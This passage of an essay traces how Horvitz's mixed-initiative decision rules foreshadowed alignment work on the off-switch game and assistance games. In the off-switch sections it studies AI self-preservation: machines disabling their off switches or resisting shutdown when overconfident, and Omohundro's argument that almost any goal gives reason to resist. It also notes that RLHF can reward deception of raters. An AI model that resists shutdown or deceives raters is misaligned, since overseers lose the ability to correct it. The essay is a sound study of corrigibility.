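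None of those authors wrote any of the four papers in the narrower group in 2026, so the subject has spread beyond them, but it has also changed. Two of the four papers are about methods for aligning language models. A third, according to AUAI's *Accepted Papers*, compares ways to make a language model safe on devices with too little memory for a second model that checks its output. These are ordinary engineering problems with a large market, and a researcher could work on them for years without having an opinion about superhuman machines.

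Established members of the community mostly kept to their usual subjects. Adnan Darwiche's 2026 paper was about when data can reveal the effect of a cause. Milind Tambe, who had chaired a subgroup of the AAAI panel, had papers in 2025 on protecting the environment and on comparing decision problems. Most other titles are about causal inference, error bars for predictions, and efficient learning.

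The field has therefore accepted safety as a legitimate subject, but few of its members have taken it up. This is a change from 2009, though a smaller one than the list of famous authors suggests. UAI's proceedings also understate what probabilists contribute, because much of the relevant work appears elsewhere. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, for instance, appeared at an AAAI workshop on safe AI. Everitt and colleagues thanked Silvia Chiappa, who co-edited the 2025 UAI proceedings, for feedback on *Agent Incentives*.

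## What the separation cost alignment research

In the 1990s, Eric Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft were trying to help people use office software, and worked out how a program should behave when it is unsure what its user wants. From 2016, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley developed much the same idea as a way to keep machines under human control. Comparing the two gives a rough measure of how much the separation set back alignment research, because it shows how much the Berkeley group had to rediscover and how much of its work was new.

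### An assistant that guesses

Horvitz's group began the Lumière project in 1993. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998, online 2013), a UAI paper, presents an influence diagram in which the user's goals are uncertain and the program chooses the action with the highest expected utility for the user. The program inferred the goals from evidence such as a sudden pause, a search through several menus, or a command the user had just undone. The Excel prototype covered about 40 kinds of problem. It offered help unasked once the probability that the user wanted it passed a threshold the user could adjust. If the user ignored the offer, the window showed a brief apology and disappeared.

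They also tested how well people could do the same job. Users worked on spreadsheet tasks while experts in another room watched their screens and typed advice, which the users thought came from an experimental help system. The experts could often identify a user's goal, but they were typically unsure of it. Bad advice caused problems because users took it seriously and started trying out whatever feature it mentioned. The experts saw this as a sign that they had guessed correctly and sent more advice like it.

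### When to act on a guess

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gave a rule for when a program should act on a guess about what the user wants. Its example was LookOut, which read a user's email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and could open the calendar and fill in the appointment.

The rule needs a utility for each of four outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Horvitz gives only symbols, so suppose the values are:

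| | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Program acts | 1 | 0 |
| Program does nothing | 0.2 | 0.7 |

If p is the probability that the user wants to schedule, the expected utilities are

acting: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

doing nothing: p × 0.2 + (1 − p) × 0.7 = 0.7 − 0.5p

These are equal when 1.5p = 0.7, so the threshold is p\* ≈ 0.47. Above it, the program should act. In general,

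p\* = harm of unwanted action / (harm of unwanted action + benefit of wanted action)

Here the harm is 0.7 − 0 = 0.7 and the benefit is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The threshold changes with the circumstances. On a larger screen, for example, an unwanted calendar covers less of what the user is reading. If that raises the utility of acting wrongly from 0 to 0.3, the harm falls to 0.4 and the threshold falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or about 0.33.

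Horvitz also let the program ask the user before acting. Suppose asking is worth 0.8 if the user wants to schedule and 0.5 if not, since a question is less of a nuisance than an unwanted calendar. If p is the probability that the user wants to schedule, the program should do nothing when p is below 0.25, ask when p is between 0.25 and about 0.71, and act when p is higher.

### The Office Assistant

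In January 1997 Microsoft shipped a descendant of Lumière as the Office Assistant, better known as Clippy. It covered thousands of possible goals, but much more crudely than Lumière. According to Horvitz and colleagues, it kept no record of the user's skill and used only the most recent actions, and it ignored even those when the user typed a question. Microsoft also left out the calculation of whether to offer help, and the Assistant showed the results of its inference only when the user asked for them.

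Salon (1997) reported that publicity for the Office Assistant still promised help before the user asked for it, although Horvitz played down the Assistant's intelligence in the same article. *Who Cares to Chat?* (2025) calls Clippy arguably the best known and most hated program of its kind. The French survey *Interfaces adaptatives Adaptation dynamique à l'utilisateur courant* (2007) argues that the Office version was too limited, compared with the prototype, for users' reactions to show whether such help was useful. The product didn't use Horvitz's rule, so its bad reputation was never a fair test of that rule.

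### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), from Russell's group, addresses a different danger. It describes a robot that can take an action at once, bypassing human control, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to produce as much value as possible for the person, but it is unsure how much the action is worth.

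Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 60% to the action being worth +10 and 40% to its being worth −10. The expected values are

acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

switching itself off: 0

waiting for a rational person to decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

A rational person stops the robot exactly when its action is bad, so the robot does best by leaving its off switch alone and waiting for the person's decision. Waiting avoids the loss from a bad action without giving up the gain from a good one.

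This works only because the person's decision carries information. If the person instead presses the switch at random 40% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the robot does better to act at once, even though it would be switched off equally often in both cases if it waited. In 2015 Nate Soares and three colleagues tried to adjust a machine's utility function so that it would accept being switched off. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Soares's group could at best make the machine indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

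Real people make mistakes. Let p be the probability that the action is good and e the probability that the person decides wrongly. With these payoffs, waiting is worth 10p − 10e and acting is worth 20p − 10, so waiting is better whenever e is less than 1 − p. The robot should therefore defer to anyone less likely to be wrong than it is. If it is 60% sure the action is good, it should defer to a person who errs less than 40% of the time, but if it is 99% sure, the person must err less than 1% of the time.

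Sometimes a machine is right not to let a person switch it off. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not offer the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident machine will be hard to correct, and one with too little confidence will be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the robot in their model can learn about the person's values only from the switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

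In Horvitz's terms, waiting is the same as asking the user a question that has no downside and always gets the right answer. With the robot's payoffs, asking is also the best choice under his 1999 rule at every probability between 0 and 1. The underlying theorem, which decision analysts had known since the 1960s, is that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who uses it well. The Lumière team had experimented with this kind of calculation to decide when to question users.

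Horvitz advised designers to give users an efficient way to stop programs like LookOut, which could not disable its own off switch. Russell's group added the case of a machine that could disable its switch, and the off-switch game showed when such a machine would have a reason to leave the switch in place.

### Learning what people want

The off-switch game is a simple case of what researchers now call an assistance game. The idea grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Russell set out in 2000. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a record of someone's behaviour to infer what reward that person is pursuing.

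Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, so in 2007 Ramachandran and Amir put a prior on the possible rewards and treated each choice as noisy evidence of the true one. Suppose a colleague is equally likely to prefer coffee or tea, and picks the preferred drink 88% of the time. One choice of coffee raises the probability that the colleague prefers coffee from 0.5 to 0.88, and a second raises it to about 0.98.

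Bayesian preference elicitation learns a user's preferences from answers to questions instead of from behaviour. A program keeps a probability distribution over the user's utilities and picks the question whose answer is expected to improve its decision most. Boutilier's work at UAI on learning people's utilities belongs to this area. A program that asks the Pathfinder patient how bad needless chemotherapy would be does the same with a single question.

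In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues saw two flaws in having a robot learn a person's reward by watching them. If the person likes coffee, a robot that adopted the reward as its own would try to drink coffee itself, when it should try to get the person some. The method also assumes that people act as if no robot were there, but someone who knows that a robot is learning from them has a reason to teach it.

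In their model, the person and the robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. In one example, the robot watches the person make two items, each either a paperclip or a staple. The robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Someone working alone would make two staples. A robot that took this at face value would conclude that staples are probably worth much more than paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.02 less than two staples, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

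*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, published by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues in 2007, was a closer precursor to this model than Lumière. It described an assistant that watches someone with a hidden goal and chooses actions to help. In a longer 2014 version, Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best actions is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a predictable effect, which means no known method is fast in every case. In their model, though, the human is part of the environment and has no reason to teach the assistant anything.

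### Whether the later work drew on the earlier

Both 2016 papers cite Fern's model, but neither cites Horvitz. Russell almost certainly knew of him, since both had been graduate students at Stanford. He and his co-authors may have thought of Lumière as interface design, a different subject from the control of intelligent machines. Horvitz's work may still have influenced the papers without being cited.

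Horvitz's rule had a following elsewhere. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of search through dialogue, reproduces his twelve principles for systems that take the initiative. Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, calls Horvitz's 1999 paper "the foundational framework" for such systems in course slides.

The duplication is clearest in recent work on language models. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that estimates the value of asking a question and of acting immediately, and asks only if asking is worth more. This is essentially Horvitz's comparison, but they derive it from assistance games and 1960s decision analysis and don't cite him.

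A language model can propose several interpretations of an ambiguous request, weigh them, and simulate how the user would answer a question, so the rule for deciding when to ask no longer needs a hand-built list of goals. The assistant also takes into account that the user can correct it afterwards, so it often doesn't need to ask first. In a test of household planning with simulated users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of their preferences, compared with 44% for an assistant trained to ask, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when they put more effort into reasoning, so general improvements in reasoning had not solved the problem.

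Horvitz's threshold can be derived in a few lines of algebra, so alignment researchers lost little time by deriving it again. Overlooking his group's Lumière experiment with hidden experts may have been a greater loss. The off-switch game treats a person's permission as evidence that an action is good, but people in the Lumière experiment had gone along with bad advice.

Suppose a person allows every good action but also 80% of bad ones. Permission then raises the probability that an action is good from 0.60 to only 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.80), or about 0.65. Waiting is still the better choice, with an expected value of 2.8 instead of 2, but a machine that took permission as proof that the action was good would be badly overconfident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered human error, but the people in their model mostly err when little is at stake, and the machine doesn't cause their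 mistakes.

The same problem affects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train AI assistants, in which people rate a model's answers. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) notes that raters can be fooled into approving unhelpful answers, which rewards deception. In 1998, the Lumière team had described a similar error that involved no deception, in which its experts mistook users' compliance for success.

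### Years of delay

Seventeen years passed between Horvitz's rule and the off-switch game. The theorem behind the game was much older, so a decision analyst could have proved the main result before the first UAI workshop. Perhaps nobody did because switching off programs like Pathfinder was not a concern.

It is less clear what an earlier proof would have achieved, because assistance games have had little practical use even since 2016. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation needed to solve them by an exponential factor and removed the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. Even so, according to Laidlaw and colleagues, before 2025 researchers had solved only games with fewer than 20 possible goals. Calculation under uncertainty was too slow, and nobody had a good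 model of how people behave.

Laidlaw and colleagues made the first large advance by training an assistant to help people build houses in the video game *Minecraft*, a task with more than 10^400 possible goals. Their assistant reduced the number of actions a simulated partner needed from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to imitate a human expert reduced it by only four. Real players rated their assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the one trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert.

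This result depended on neural networks combined with a search method that DeepMind published only in 2017. If researchers had written down assistance games in 1999, they would still have had to wait for most of this. They could have studied small examples and human behaviour in the meantime, so the delay set research back, but by much less than seventeen years.

### People and money

By one count, reported in *Safety Research & Resources*, the number of people working full-time on AI safety rose from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, including 600 in technical research. The 2025 count covers organisations that explicitly describe their work as AI safety. The careers charity 80,000 Hours also includes researchers at large AI companies and universities, and estimates several thousand.

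There is no comparable count for the years before 2015. According to Longterm Wiki, the technical side has grown by about 21% a year since 2020. Extending that rate back to 2015 gives about 90 people, although the true rate may have been quite different before 2020. Russell's 2014 plan to work out a technical framework involved only about a dozen researchers.

In a field that small, a few recruits would have made a difference. In 2015, 1,634 authors published at the two leading machine learning conferences. If one in fifty had been working on safety, that would have been about 33 people, or over a third of the estimated 90. Professors also train students. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was a graduate student when he was first author on both 2016 papers from Russell's group.

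Researchers in probabilistic reasoning did not need to believe in a machine takeover to contribute to alignment. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first provably efficient methods for a person and an assistant to learn to work together over many rounds. Its co-authors include Russell and Michael Jordan. Jordan had dismissed stories of uncontrollable machines as science fiction that same year, but the mathematics evidently interested him. Other sceptics might have contributed ten or twenty years earlier if somebody had given them a problem of this kind.

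Funding followed a similar pattern. Longterm Wiki gives a second-hand figure of $110 million to $130 million for philanthropic funding of AI safety in 2024. The Future of Life Institute's first round of grants, in 2015, averages about $2.2 million a year if spread over three years. The field had other income, since the Singularity Institute had its own donors, but academic researchers had almost nowhere to apply for funding before 2015.

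Both 2016 papers acknowledge support from the Future of Life Institute and from government funders, the US defence research agency DARPA for one and the National Science Foundation for the other. Government funders would contribute once the work looked like ordinary AI research. Probabilists who had won government grants for medical programs might have persuaded them to contribute earlier, but nobody knows because hardly anyone tried.

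### Missing critics

Early safety claims also lacked the kind of criticism that the UAI community could have provided. At the first AGI conference in 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to protect itself, since it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. Others replied that a machine would resist being switched off only if its designers had programmed it to. Eight years later, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described the debate as still "largely relying on informal arguments".

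Their calculation showed that both sides were partly wrong. A machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself, unless its supervisor is perfectly rational. It has no such reason if it is uncertain enough about its objective and its supervisor is reasonably sensible. Anyone who taught decision analysis could have worked this out in 2008, but few of them had heard the claim, and fewer took it seriously.

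Criticism came quickly once the argument had a mathematical form. Nine months later, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and called the original assumptions typically unrealistic. That paper grew out of a workshop linked to MIRI, so the safety community could produce such criticism when it had a precise argument to examine. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirmed in a more realistic setting that a machine dealing with an imperfect human will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

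The separation probably also made both groups somewhat less credible, but this is mostly guesswork. AI researchers would have found warnings from well-known probabilists harder to dismiss than warnings from outsiders. But Good had excellent credentials in 1965, and most of his profession still ignored the subject. The AAAI panel's reassurances may have made some people less willing to trust AI researchers later, but no survey seems to have tested this.

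### The case that little was lost

The most serious objection to all of this is that the systems that became powerful were not the ones this community built. A designer of Lumière could read the probability of a user's goal from a labelled node, but a large neural network has no such node. Training searches for a program that scores well, and even if the score comes from an assistance game, the program it finds may not keep track of its uncertainty about people at all. In that case, theorems about an agent that maximises expected utility are of little help in predicting how the program will behave.

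The history of the safety community supports this objection. The Singularity Institute started early, but much of its technical work was about machines that prove theorems, not neural networks. A hundred probabilists who joined in 1999 would probably have focused on the wrong systems too, and their skill at building those systems would have given them even more reason to.

The separation also didn't prevent the development of RLHF, the training method that companies adopted. Christiano and five colleagues published an influential version for deep learning in 2017, when the networks it needed were still fairly new. The colleagues included Dario Amodei, who had argued with Yudkowsky about testing in 2013, and Shane Legg and Jan Leike, who had both worked on the theory of ideal agents. Researchers probably could not have developed this method in 1999, when no network was worth training that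 way.

The older mathematics was in journals anyone could read. Everitt and colleagues used existing results on influence diagrams when they needed them, and Russell's group did the same with results on the value of information. Russell had his idea about uncertain objectives between 2012 and 2014, and two formal papers on it were out by the end of 2016. If borrowing took so little time, the two communities had little need to meet beforehand.

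An earlier start on alignment research could even have done harm. If more probabilists had taken an interest in AGI, more people might have tried to build it, as McAllester was doing in 2009. Safety research might also have helped them build it, as Yudkowsky had feared.

This case is convincing about theorems, which are easy to borrow, but less convincing about people, who are also needed to review papers and supervise students. Researchers who had bet early on the wrong systems could have retrained. Many people in machine learning moved to neural networks after 2012, and a probabilist who had spent the previous decade thinking about control could have moved with them. The shortage of such people would have mattered most in the next few years, when deep learning was advancing quickly and perhaps 90 people were doing technical work on safety.

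The theory has also proved less dependent on the old systems than the objection implies. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues applied it to language models without any training, and it improved their behaviour. But their assistant still relies on the language model to estimate what the user wants and how good each action would be, and the theory can't correct errors in those estimates. Adding researchers doesn't guarantee success either. The field nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, and alignment is still unsolved.

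### How one could find out

An experiment could test whether the neglected idea, assistance games, would have helped alignment research. Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to train a language model in an assistance game. The messages in a chat would be the moves, a written description of a task would be the hidden goal, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Researchers could train one copy of a network this way and another by RLHF, then compare how often the two models deceive people and how readily they accept correction. If the first did much better, that would suggest the field lost a lot during the years when hardly anyone studied assistance games. If the two behaved alike, the case that little was lost would be much stronger.

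Historians could also approach the question by listing the safety methods that AI companies use in 2026 and working out the earliest date anyone could have developed each one. Methods that need a large language model for testing could not have come much sooner, whoever had been working on the problem, but a method that needs only probability theory and a few volunteers, like the Lumière experiment, could have come in the 1990s.

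One could also measure the value of the missing critics by collecting informal claims from the early safety literature, finding out when a technically trained outsider first examined each one, and recording how long mistakes lasted before and after that. Omohundro's claim went eight years without a formal test, while the off-switch game drew a substantial correction in nine months. If most other claims showed the same pattern, weak criticism would have been one of the separation's more harmful effects. It would matter less if the safety community usually found its own mistakes just as fast.
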